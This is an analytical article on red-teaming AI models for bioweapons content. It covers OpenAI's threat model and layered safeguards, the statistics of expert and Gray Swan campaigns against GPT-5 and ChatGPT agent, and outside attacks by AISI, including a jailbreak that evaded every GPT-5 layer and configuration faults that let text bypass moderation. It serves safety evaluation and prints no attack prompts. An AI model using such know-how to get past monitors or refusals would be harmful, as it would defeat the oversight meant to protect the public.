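# Red-teaming AI models for bioweapons content when an output monitor is the last barrier

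## What is being tested, and what stands between the model and the user

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people attack it as an adversary would. AI developers hire biologists to do this before release, to find out whether a model will write text that could help someone build a biological weapon. In 2025, biologists testing OpenAI's GPT-5 filed 46 reports of possible failures. Three contained specific information that OpenAI thought practically useful for weapons development. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, reports that a separate program called the generation monitor would have blocked all three.

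The model failed, but according to OpenAI the product would not have. How reassuring that is depends on what the monitor checks, when it checks it, and which harm OpenAI designed it to prevent.

### The threat model

A threat model describes who might do harm with a system and how. GPT-5's threat model appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which the company published three weeks earlier for a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code. The threat model has two pathways. In the first, a novice uses the model to acquire or create a known biological threat and then deploy it. In the second, the model helps an expert create, modify and deploy a known threat. Both depend on uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with other resources alone. The novice pathway is the official trigger for OpenAI's safeguards. The company added the expert pathway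 after outside specialists raised it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI and its advisers worked through the stages of a weapons effort and catalogued dozens of techniques to decide where a model might make a difference. They prioritized steps where failure would stop or seriously delay an attacker, where states, terrorist groups and lone attackers all face the same obstacle, and where AI would handle much of the task. OpenAI concluded from this that an attacker would have to keep returning to the model over weeks or months.

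If one leaked answer is not enough, the defender gets many chances to notice misuse, and the greatest danger is a method that keeps working. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give what its developer trained it to withhold, and a universal one works across many harmful requests. This reasoning seems to fit novices better than experts, who may lack only a few pieces and need fewer sessions with the model, though OpenAI gives the same time span for both. The company also lists developments that would make it revisit its assumptions, including the public release of very capable models and changes in the number and regulation of laboratories that run experiments for clients.

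### The content categories

OpenAI cannot simply bar the subject. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate research and weapons work. The threat model therefore comes with a classification of content, which has three main categories:

- *Biological weaponization* is help that belongs to real weapons work and is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as help with defeating the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.
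- *High-risk dual-use biology* is any help that gives meaningful uplift in designing, modifying, propagating, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. Research on vaccines and drugs can fall here too.
- *Low-risk dual-use biology* is general explanation and overview that would not directly equip anyone to do laboratory or computational work, or to obtain materials.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse everything in the weaponization category and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. Content is actionable if it is specific and accurate enough to help someone carry out a step. A request about a virus can fall into either dual-use category, depending on how detailed the answer is. The model may explain how such viruses replicate but may not provide a working protocol. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) justifies this limit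 on the grounds that step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments can be risky in the wrong hands. It says the public version of a model should offer enough to support an expert's understanding but not enough for a novice to complete the work.

GPT-5's training depends even more on this line. Older models learned to comply or refuse based on whether the request looked permissible, which OpenAI found brittle when users obscured their purpose. The newer method, "safe-completions", focuses on whether the answer is safe. The model may respond to a doubtful question as long as the answer stays general, so a tester who gets a page of virology from GPT-5 has not necessarily found a failure.

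It also means that a failure can be judged by two standards, which give very different counts. Most of the GPT-5 reports contained some text that broke OpenAI's policy, but only the three met the higher standard of practical use. Anyone quoting a number of successful attacks needs to say which standard they mean. Accuracy matters as well as detail. Experts who tried ChatGPT agent without its refusals found errors that could delay a semi-experienced person by months, and a layman would have had no way to spot them. OpenAI concedes that specialists do not fully agree on where the boundary lies in dual-use work, and says it errs towards refusing too much.

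OpenAI applies different limits to customers it has vetted. On 30 October 2026, it launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development with the same weights (the numerical parameters that fix a model's behaviour) as its main model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), GPT-Rosalind-6 is available only to approved organisations and refuses fewer dual-use questions, but it still refuses requests for help with biological weapons. These users can therefore get answers in the high-risk dual-use category but not in the weaponization category.

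### A request on its way through the layers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* in 2025. The brief distinguishes safeguards inside the model from safeguards in the system around it. Either kind could apply when a user asks ChatGPT for the working details of a procedure with a dangerous pathogen.

The first barrier is the model's own safety training, which should make it decline or answer only in general terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. A jailbreak can therefore still bring out the knowledge.

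A topical classifier, a fast filter outside the model, checks whether content concerns biology and, if so, passes it to the generation monitor. The monitor can stop only what the classifier sends it, so a claim that the monitor "would have blocked" something is true only if the classifier would have passed it on. OpenAI therefore sets the classifier to catch nearly all biology content and accepts that it will also pass along a fair amount of other content.

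The generation monitor is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in text before giving a verdict. It assigns the response to one of the content categories, or to none, and this determines whether the user may see the text. OpenAI favours recall (the share of dangerous items the monitor flags) over precision (the share of flagged items that are dangerous), so the monitor sometimes blocks harmless science.

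In each turn of a conversation, these checks cover the user's messages, the final output and external tool calls, which are requests the model sends to a browser or another program. But ChatGPT agent also shows its progress as it works, and OpenAI acknowledges that users could briefly see disallowed biological text in that display, or in a summary of the model's reasoning, even if the system then blocks the answer. OpenAI thinks these fragments are unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

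Timing raises a similar difficulty. GPT-5 was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology that it also released through its API, which other companies use to build their own products. OpenAI describes two ways of monitoring output there. It may hold back all output to a flagged user until the monitor has cleared it, so dangerous text never arrives but the answer is delayed. Or it may run the monitor while the model is still writing and cut the answer off when something harmful turns up, by which time the user already has the earlier text. OpenAI doesn't say how much text that tends to be, and the word "blocked" covers both arrangements.

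Through the API, OpenAI deals with a developer, who in turn deals with the user. Developers can use an API field to attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the developer. OpenAI recommends the field to developers whose traffic repeatedly contains requests for harmful biology, and may withdraw access from those who decline to use it. Some customers have contracts under which OpenAI keeps no record of their output, but the company still screens that output for dangerous biology.

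The last layer is account enforcement, which detects, reviews and bans users who seek prohibited content. A blocked response triggers an automated review and, where needed, a human one. Reviewers, who include specialists in biological threats, can ban the user, look for the same person behind other accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. Only this layer deals with behaviour over time, so the assumption about weeks or months of probing matters here. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without intruding on privacy or flagging honest researchers. OpenAI tested its own process on two days of traffic from red-teamers. Every tester active on those days was queued for high-risk review, and staff banned the accounts. That is a good result, but people who probe the system all day should be easy to spot, so the trial is weaker evidence that the process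 would catch a patient user who asks rarely.

A blocked request may still get an answer from another model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and, with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has verified. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, and a different model, Opus 5, then answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred virology and toxicology. Early tests of version 5.2 in November showed about 40% fewer biology blocks than version 5.1. The company says that 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before, but the block counts alone cannot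 confirm this, since a count can fall because the classifier raises fewer false alarms or because it misses more harmful content.

OpenAI still defends its layered approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, arguing that when one layer fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm. This works best if the layers fail for different reasons, or, as the Frontier Model Forum puts it, have "uncorrelated failure modes". OpenAI's layers may not, because the company built the model's training and the monitor on the same classification of content. A gap in that classification could affect both layers.

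### Kinds of test

When a developer reports that testers obtained dangerous biology from a model, it matters a great deal which safeguards were running at the time.

A capability test can be run without any safeguards in place. The developer makes a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, and measures what it can do. OpenAI gave seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity three to five hours each with a helpful-only ChatGPT agent, and they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. Such a rating indicates what would be at stake if every safeguard failed, but it doesn't measure whether any of them would fail. OpenAI treats these results as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better prompting or further training might draw out more.

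Developers strip out refusals because they can hide what a model knows, as the results for GPT-Rosalind-6 show. It answered 78.3% of a set of biological risk questions correctly, against 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra, although the two share the same weights and OpenAI gave the newer release no further training. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%, so Astra's score is much too low as a measure of its knowledge. According to Infobae, OpenAI corrects for this by also computing a score that counts every refusal as a right answer, which put Rosalind at 85.0%, above the 80% that the company takes as a sign of high capability.

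A refusal test examines the model with its safety training restored but without the other safeguards. The developer runs a fixed set of prompts and counts the safe replies, which include both refusals and suitably general answers to dual-use questions. One of OpenAI's sets consists of hard prompts that biologists wrote while trying to break earlier safeguards. GPT-5's reasoning version replied safely to 92.1% of them, and OpenAI says the other layers of protection have to handle the rest. Because the company chose these prompts for their difficulty, the 7.9% failure rate doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

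In an end-to-end test, the tester tries to get usable content out of the product with all its layers in place. Most people who are good at breaking models cannot judge whether the biology they extract is dangerous, and most biologists have little practice in breaking models, so OpenAI pairs them for its most demanding tests. Testers often work towards a rubric, a list of points that an answer must contain, which lets a specialist score how complete the extracted material is. The product they test may differ slightly from the one released. The biologists who tested ChatGPT agent worked with early versions of the system-level protections, and OpenAI later patched some of the weaknesses they found.

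The GPT-5 finding belongs partly to each of the last two kinds. The testers observed that the model wrote three usable answers, but the claim that the monitor would have blocked them is about what the complete product would have done.

### Capability thresholds

Developers do not apply all of these safeguards to every model. OpenAI decides using its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model is "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Because the comparison is with 2021 tools, a model can count as High even when a rival's model would help just as much. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model externally, as well as security controls to protect the model.

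A model is "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could, once connected to laboratory equipment, make a regulated or novel threat with no human involved. OpenAI had no safeguards ready for that level when it wrote the framework in April 2025, and the framework required it to halt development until it had specified some.

OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning version as High as a precaution, while saying it lacked definitive evidence that either could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The presence of a generation monitor therefore doesn't prove that the model behind it is dangerous.

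The levels remain in use, though their wording may change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same day that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act, leaves the older framework in force. In biology, OpenAI rated GPT-Rosalind-6 High at the end of October, one level below Critical.

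The second biology threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, CB-2, concerns novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a revision of CB-2 among the policy changes up to August. In November the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Fable's classifiers still block biology, so at Anthropic, as at OpenAI, blocking starts below the level for novel weapons.

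How close a model has come to the higher level is largely a matter of judgement. In Anthropic's exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams of experts worked on difficult scenarios with the model's help, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company's decision but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what higher score would have changed it.

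## Expert campaigns: how often testers obtained usable content

More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5 before its release. They tested subjects including biological weapons, planning violent attacks, and hijacking the model through text planted in web pages. OpenAI devoted three campaigns in this programme to biological weapons. One looked for jailbreaks through the API, one compared GPT-5 with an older model, and one measured how complete an answer testers could extract. The three usable answers came from the API campaign, the only one of the three for which OpenAI published the hours worked.

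### The API campaign

OpenAI contracted 19 people with doctorates in biological fields and gave them ten days of API access to GPT-5's reasoning version. About half had substantial experience red-teaming earlier OpenAI models this way. OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology, so they could focus on using the model to speed up work with biological design software. The team discussed their work and built on each other's discoveries in a shared Slack channel. Their task was to find jailbreaks and to judge how much useful information an attacker could get in a short time.

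They worked about 380 hours in total, or 20 hours each, to produce the 46 reports, of which OpenAI judged three practically useful.

Testers submitted about one report for every 8 hours of work and obtained one useful answer for every 127 hours, which is about three weeks of full-time work for one person. About one report in 15 was useful.

The figure of 127 hours per useful answer is very uncertain. If testers found useful answers at random and at a steady rate, three in 380 hours would be compatible with anything from one every 43 hours to one every 614 (a 95% interval). The rate probably wasn't steady, because most of the effort in breaking a model goes into finding a method that works, and further answers take little effort after that. This is why OpenAI worries most about universal jailbreaks. A fourth answer might have taken an hour if the first three all came late in the ten days and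 from a single method, but 127 hours is a better guide to how long it would take if they came from unrelated efforts. OpenAI doesn't say how the three answers were found, or whether the experienced red-teamers or the computational biologists found them.

The rate is also hard to apply to real attackers. The testers had doctorates, colleagues to consult and no fear of losing their accounts, so a novice would presumably do worse in the same time and might not recognise a useful answer. But a real attacker could keep trying for much longer than ten days. At one useful answer every 127 hours, someone working full time for three months would get about four. Whether four answers would matter depends on whether OpenAI is right that a weapons effort needs repeated help over weeks or months.

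Microsoft's red team separately attacked GPT-5 across 18 kinds of harm and came to a similar view, though it did not publish a success rate. Attacks tailored over several turns occasionally succeeded, but they took a lot of effort and generally produced content of moderate severity.

### What "would have been blocked" could mean

OpenAI says the generation monitor would have blocked the three useful answers, which implies that it didn't block them during the test. This suggests that the testers worked against the model without a monitor, and that OpenAI checked their results against it afterwards. But in describing the comparison between GPT-5 and the older model, OpenAI says that a prototype of the monitoring system was running in all the bioweapons campaigns. It doesn't explain how the two statements fit together.

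Both could be true in a few ways. The most reassuring possibility is that the prototype recorded its verdicts without withholding any text. The testers would then have seen the three answers because the monitor wasn't set to block them, and OpenAI would be reporting the verdicts that the monitor gave at the time.

Alternatively, the prototype may have been blocking text but missed these three answers, the only ones that turned out to matter. A later version would then have caught them when OpenAI ran them through it. That success would be weak evidence if OpenAI had used the same answers to improve the monitor, since a program usually does well on the examples its developers used to fix it.

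The monitor may also have cut an answer off too late, after useful text had reached the tester.

OpenAI says it didn't retest GPT-5's system-level protections because they run on the same models as ChatGPT agent's. So a finished monitor existed by mid-July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. The "prototype" was probably an earlier version of that monitor, which would fit both explanations, but OpenAI gives no dates for the campaign.

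Even on the most favourable reading, checking finished answers is a much easier test for a monitor than stopping someone who is trying to get past it. An attacker who is blocked can change the request and try again, which a tester who has already received a complete and dangerous answer has no reason to do. If nothing was blocking the testers, they also had no reason to make the model's output look harmless, so the three answers may have been easy for the monitor to recognise. When the UK's AI Security Institute attacked the model and the monitor together, it found a jailbreak that got past every layer. Checking answers afterwards also leaves out a disadvantage for the attacker, since each blocked attempt would have brought the account closer to human review.

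OpenAI's claim covers only the three useful answers, not the other 43 reports, most of which contained forbidden content of some kind. Knowing what the monitor would have done with those 43 would have been more informative, because three is a very small sample for estimating how often a monitor works.

### Three out of three

If the monitor blocks each answer like these independently with probability *p*, it blocks all three with probability *p*³. A monitor that misses half of all dangerous answers would still block all three one time in eight (0.5³ = 0.125).

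Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would give a perfect score less than a 5% chance. Setting *p*³ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.37. Three blocked out of three therefore supports, with one-sided confidence of 95%, the claim that the monitor blocks more than about 37% of such answers, but no stronger claim.

If a monitor blocks all *n* useful answers it is tested on, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its block rate is the *n*th root of 0.05. It takes 29 blocked answers in a row to show a block rate of at least 90%, 59 to show 95%, and 299 to show 99%. At the API campaign's rate, experts would need nearly 7,500 hours to produce 59 useful answers, more than OpenAI's testers spent on GPT-5 in all subjects combined.

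The monitor might well stop 99% of dangerous answers, and such a monitor would probably stop all three. But one that stops only 60% would also stop all three about one time in five, so the campaign could not distinguish between them.

The three answers may not be independent either, because the testers shared what they found. If all three came from one method, they are closer to a single trial, and a single success supports a lower limit of only 5%.

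### The comparison and rubric campaigns

The other two campaigns tested whether GPT-5 was safer than o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. In the comparison campaign, people who held or were studying for doctorates tried to create harmful conversations and rated which model behaved more safely. OpenAI modelled this campaign on its one about violent attacks, in which testers saw both models' answers side by side without knowing which was which. The biology testers rated GPT-5 safer 60.0% of the time, with a 95% interval from 53.2% to 66.9%.

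The result modestly favours GPT-5, since an even split would be 50%. The interval is about as wide as 200 independent comparisons would give. In the campaign on violent attacks, GPT-5 won 65.1% of the time, and the interval was just over a fifth as wide.

This preference doesn't measure how often either model gives dangerous help. Testers could prefer GPT-5 in 60% of cases whether both models routinely gave usable instructions or neither ever did. GPT-5 may also have benefited from staying general when a question is doubtful, which OpenAI says is part of what the testers rated as safer.

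In the rubric campaign, each tester worked with one model and tried to score as high as possible on ten rubrics about biological weapons. OpenAI scored the answers throughout the conversation and compared the two models from the same starting text. Their scores were similar, though o3 often disclosed slightly more.

This is a modest result for a model with new safety training, although GPT-5 was also the more capable of the two, so one might have expected it to disclose more. The prototype monitor makes the result harder to interpret, because if it withheld the worst answers from both models, their scores would understate the difference between them.

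### The Gray Swan contest

OpenAI also had a larger, less specialised group test GPT-5. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, runs an online arena where people try to break them. Its participants made 28,367 attempts against ten bioweapons rubrics and submitted 277 high-quality reports of jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%.

A rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.98% chance of success, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success about 60% of the time. In practice, some people are much better at this than others, and someone with a working method can repeat it. OpenAI doesn't report the number of participants or how the successes were spread among them. The rate also depends on how many hopeless attempts people made, so nobody can convert it into hours to compare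 it with the API campaign.

OpenAI sorted the 277 reports into six methods and reviewed ten examples of each. It found that the generation monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. OpenAI says the other two were not dangerous and that the rubrics had scored them too high.

If the 60 examples were independent trials, they would be much stronger evidence than three. They would support a block rate above 90% even with the two disputed answers counted as misses, and that lower limit would rise to 95% without those answers.

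But the examples came from only six methods, ten from each, and answers produced by the same method are likely to resemble each other. A monitor that detects one of them will probably detect the other nine, so those nine add less information than nine independent examples would.

Under the standard correction, ten examples from each of six methods count as 60 / (1 + 9*r*) independent examples, where *r* measures how alike the monitor's verdicts are on answers from the same method, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 1, the 60 examples count as six.

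| How one counts the reviewed answers | Blocked | Lower limit on the block rate (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 independent answers, with the two disputed ones as misses | 58 of 60 | 90% |
| 58 independent answers, without the disputed ones | 58 of 58 | 95% |
| Partly alike within each method (*r* = 0.5), worth about 11 | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| Identical within each method (*r* = 1), worth 6 | 6 of 6 | 61% |

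The contest results can't show which row is right. The monitor made no mistakes there, so there was no way to measure how strongly its mistakes cluster by method.

These six methods are only the ones that participants found. An attacker needs just one that the monitor fails to recognise, and the contest doesn't show how many such methods exist. OpenAI also reviewed ten examples of each method regardless of how common it was, so 58 out of 60 is not an estimate of the rate across all 277 reports.

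Contest participants, not all of them biologists, met a block every four messages on average when they tried to jailbreak the system. Someone who sent a hundred messages would therefore set off about 25 blocks, each of which can start a review of the account. This supports OpenAI's view that a persistent attacker is conspicuous. But if messages were being blocked during the contest, it is unclear, as with the API campaign, how participants obtained the 58 answers that OpenAI says the monitor would have stopped. OpenAI says it counted jailbroken content and blocks in concurrent exercises, so perhaps only one of them had the blocking switched on.

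### The ChatGPT agent campaign

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had run an expert campaign on ChatGPT agent in a setup much closer to the real product. It recruited 16 members of its Red Teaming Network, a pool of outside testers. All 16 had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier tests of this kind. They worked in a pre-release version of the web interface, with the model's safety training and early versions of the system-level protections in place.

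Each tester chose a rubric that represented part of the threat model and tried to score as highly as possible on it. Testers submitted one or more conversations when they thought that, taken together, these were unsafe. This accounted for the risk that someone could assemble dangerous information from answers that looked harmless individually. Testers made 110 submissions that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been needlessly cautious.

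Of these 179 submissions, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it dealt with all 16 before release, either by changing its moderation or product or by deciding, after manual review, that the content was allowed.

| Campaign | Testers | Effort | Reports | Serious cases | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, API | 19 with biology doctorates | About 380 hours | 46 | 3 | OpenAI's judgement of practical use |
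| GPT-5, Gray Swan contest | Arena participants, number unpublished | 28,367 attempts | 277 | 58 of 60 reviewed | Rubrics, then OpenAI's review |
| ChatGPT agent | 16 with biosafety doctorates | Hours unpublished | 179 | Up to 16 | Rubrics with expert guidance, then OpenAI's review |

About 9% of the ChatGPT agent submissions crossed the threshold, while OpenAI judged 6.5% of the GPT-5 reports useful. The lower figure for GPT-5 is not evidence of progress, because the standards were different, a submission could contain several conversations, and the ChatGPT agent testers also submitted material they thought was safe.

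The 16 cases are in one way more worrying than the three from GPT-5, because the testers were using the product with its early protections switched on. The text had presumably passed a monitor and reached their screens, so no one can claim that a monitor would have blocked it. But OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 16 it fixed and how many it decided to allow, so the number of real failures could be anywhere from none to 16.

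Patching known cases shows only that those particular conversations would now fail, or at least that OpenAI intended them to. To learn whether the protections had improved in general, the same experts would have to make new attempts against the patched system, and OpenAI reports no such test.

### Who decides that an answer is actionable

All these counts depend on judgement. In the API campaign, OpenAI decided which of the 46 reports were practically useful, and it mentions no second opinion. The company has an interest in a low number. Publishing the answers for others to check would spread the dangerous content, but an outside reviewer could score all 46 in confidence and publish only the totals.

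Because only three reports were judged useful, a few misjudgments by OpenAI's reviewers would change the result substantially. If they wrongly dismissed two of the 43 other reports, there would be five useful answers, and the average time per useful answer would fall from 127 hours to 76. If they overrated one of the three, it would rise to 190 hours.

In the Gray Swan review, OpenAI looked at attempts that the rubrics had counted as successes and found two that it thought harmless. It reports no similar review of the 28,090 attempts that didn't become successful reports, so dangerous answers among them may have been missed. If one in a thousand of those attempts contained a dangerous answer, the total would rise by 28. The ChatGPT agent campaign was better designed to catch such misses, because testers also submitted conversations that they believed to be safe and OpenAI reviewed them.

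Rubrics make grading more consistent, but an answer can contain every point a rubric rewards without being of practical use. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, encountered this problem in 2026 when it tested a version of GPT-6 Astra without refusals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one answer was the first that SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both criteria of a test of weapons-related skill, but its expert reviewers had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability and were uncertain whether it would work in practice. Conversely, an answer that covers a single point very well would score badly on a rubric, even though that point might be the only one that an experienced attacker lacks.

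Accuracy is particularly hard to judge, and it matters because wrong instructions may be useless or may even hold an attacker back. Checking facts is hard even for ordinary questions. When OpenAI had people check the claims in everyday ChatGPT answers, they agreed with its automated grader 75% of the time, and when staff reviewed the disagreements, the grader tended to be right more often than the people. The claims in a weapons protocol are harder to check, and nobody can responsibly check them by trying the protocol.

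Two biologists may also agree on what an answer says and how accurate it is, but disagree about whether it is ordinary dual-use science. This probably happened with the ChatGPT agent submissions that crossed the risk threshold but that OpenAI then ruled were allowed. OpenAI thinks its policy errs on the side of caution, which would make its first count too high. But allowing answers that an expert has scored as risky lowers the count, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it made those decisions.

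### The 2026 system cards

OpenAI still hires people to attack its models, but its account of GPT-6 Astra's biological safeguards gives no figure comparable to the 46 reports in 380 hours. Much of the testing is now automatic. OpenAI used other models to search for new jailbreaks, vary known ones and check that old ones no longer worked. One part of this effort used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, counting only the time Astra spent answering. The attacking programs could see Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary users could not.

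OpenAI reports that jailbreaks from earlier testing had not become materially more effective. Its more specific results concern cybersecurity, where the searches also found new jailbreaks that OpenAI then addressed. OpenAI does not report how many jailbreaks, if any, the searches found for biology.

Four private organisations also attacked Astra with a mixture of human experts and automated tools. A special API showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI says that none of the four found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria.

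This result sounds better than the three useful answers from GPT-5, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI was counting something different. It first assessed how much of the prohibited content a jailbreak gave access to, and then whether the model remained as capable during the attack. A method that produced one useful biological answer might not have met these criteria, but it would have counted as a success in 2025.

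A result of zero also means little without knowing how much testing was done, and OpenAI gives no hours or number of attempts for the four organisations. If they had spent 380 hours on biology between them, as the GPT-5 testers did, finding nothing would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one success every 127 hours, the same rate that the GPT-5 testers achieved.

OpenAI reports that, on a fixed set of prompts written by attacker models, Astra without the monitor refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks and 98.2% of the severe ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 5.8% and 10.3%. The gap exaggerates the improvement, because the attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the high score doesn't come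 only from Astra learning to recognise one attacker's style.

OpenAI also ran a test in which the attacker read each answer and adjusted its approach. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. This measure is closer to a real attacker's situation than the Gray Swan rate, because a real attacker needs only one success. But the attackers were programs, and the test again left out the safeguards around the model.

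SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. So about one in six of the requests it should have refused got some kind of answer. In its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio noted that such answers vary greatly in risk. The 2025 API campaign separated dangerous answers from the rest with its second count, which covered only useful answers.

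OpenAI still expects an attacker to need repeated help, so it worries less about any single answer. That priority is sensible for defending against novices, but it is a less convincing reason to stop publishing the count, which was the only figure that let outsiders estimate how much effort an expert needs to get a useful answer.

Google's published results are even harder to compare. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, reports internal safety results as percentage changes from another model. The company notes that these results come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red-teaming. They show whether one model did better than the other, but not how often an expert could get usable content from either.

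Anthropic relies heavily on experts, but mostly to find out how much its models can do. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists expert red-teaming and uplift trials among the results on biological risk. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic asked participants to plan catastrophic biological scenarios with the model's help. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both feasible and greatly improved by the model. The model tended to over-complicate its plans and could not reliably tell workable approaches from unworkable ones. *Section 2* of the summary describes a smaller chemical weapons exercise, in which two experts in chemical weapons defence found that the model could speed up work but was incapable of new insights.

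These findings matter more as the models improve. In *Claude Fable 5*, the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. MCNAIR, an outside group, examined the decision on the next version in its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. It concluded that most of Anthropic's case rests on the model's failure to show good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice when experts and non-experts red-teamed it.

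The GPT-5 campaign tried to measure how many hours an expert would need to get a workable answer past the classifiers that protect the public version. An expert who finds a model's plan unworkable learns about the model's ability, but not about how long that would take.

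## Attacks by outside bodies on the whole system

Outside organisations have come closer to measuring how hard it is to get dangerous text past every safeguard, because they attack the model, the monitor and the surrounding product together. OpenAI gave early versions of its systems to two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, also attacked ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

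These attackers mostly looked for universal jailbreaks. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI gave the government testers a set of biological questions so they could concentrate on finding a method that worked across the set.

### What the testers could see

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), AISI had access to unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that AISI could examine others separately, and it disabled account bans. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

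AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and learn why it blocked a request, which saved a lot of guesswork. It also faced no bans, so it could keep trying indefinitely. An ordinary attacker sees little more than whether an answer arrives. AISI was therefore much more likely than an outsider to find a weakness, and an outsider would probably need longer than AISI did.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much this access helps. Measuring it would require comparing two equally skilled teams, one with the inside information and one without. A vulnerability that AISI found with help still counts, because security engineers usually assume that an attacker will eventually learn how a system works.

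### Seven attacks on ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 AISI began testing o3 with an earlier version of the safeguards. After each round of attacks, OpenAI patched what AISI had found and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. Over four rounds AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by the time it released the product in July, and said it would give AISI the updated system for further testing.

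The attacks carried over from o3 to ChatGPT agent. An attacker who spends weeks developing a method may therefore be able to keep using it when the developer releases a new model, unless the developer has fixed the weakness first.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the seven attacks AISI found in each of the four rounds, so it's unclear whether AISI was running out of attacks to find. Counts of five, one, one and none would suggest that it might have been, while two, two, two and one would suggest that a fifth round would have turned up more.

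By the time GPT-5 came out in August, AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to train its classifiers further, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. Some of the faults were in the product's configuration and allowed harmful content in or out without triggering moderation.

Configuration faults like these weaken any claim that the monitor "would have blocked" an answer, because a monitor can't block text that never reaches it. OpenAI says end-to-end testing, which can reveal such faults, was especially useful.

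### The attack that passed every layer of GPT-5

AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making the model less capable. The generation monitor flagged the resulting output, but one jailbreak evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card on the day of GPT-5's release.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that the monitor would have blocked the experts' three useful answers, because AISI was trying to get text past the monitor. But the claim doesn't cover answers the same experts might have obtained with AISI's method.

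The monitor flagged the results of AISI's other jailbreaks, even though the attackers were skilled and had read the monitor's reasoning. This supports OpenAI's confidence in the monitor, but OpenAI says only that there were "multiple" jailbreaks, so outsiders cannot calculate a block rate.

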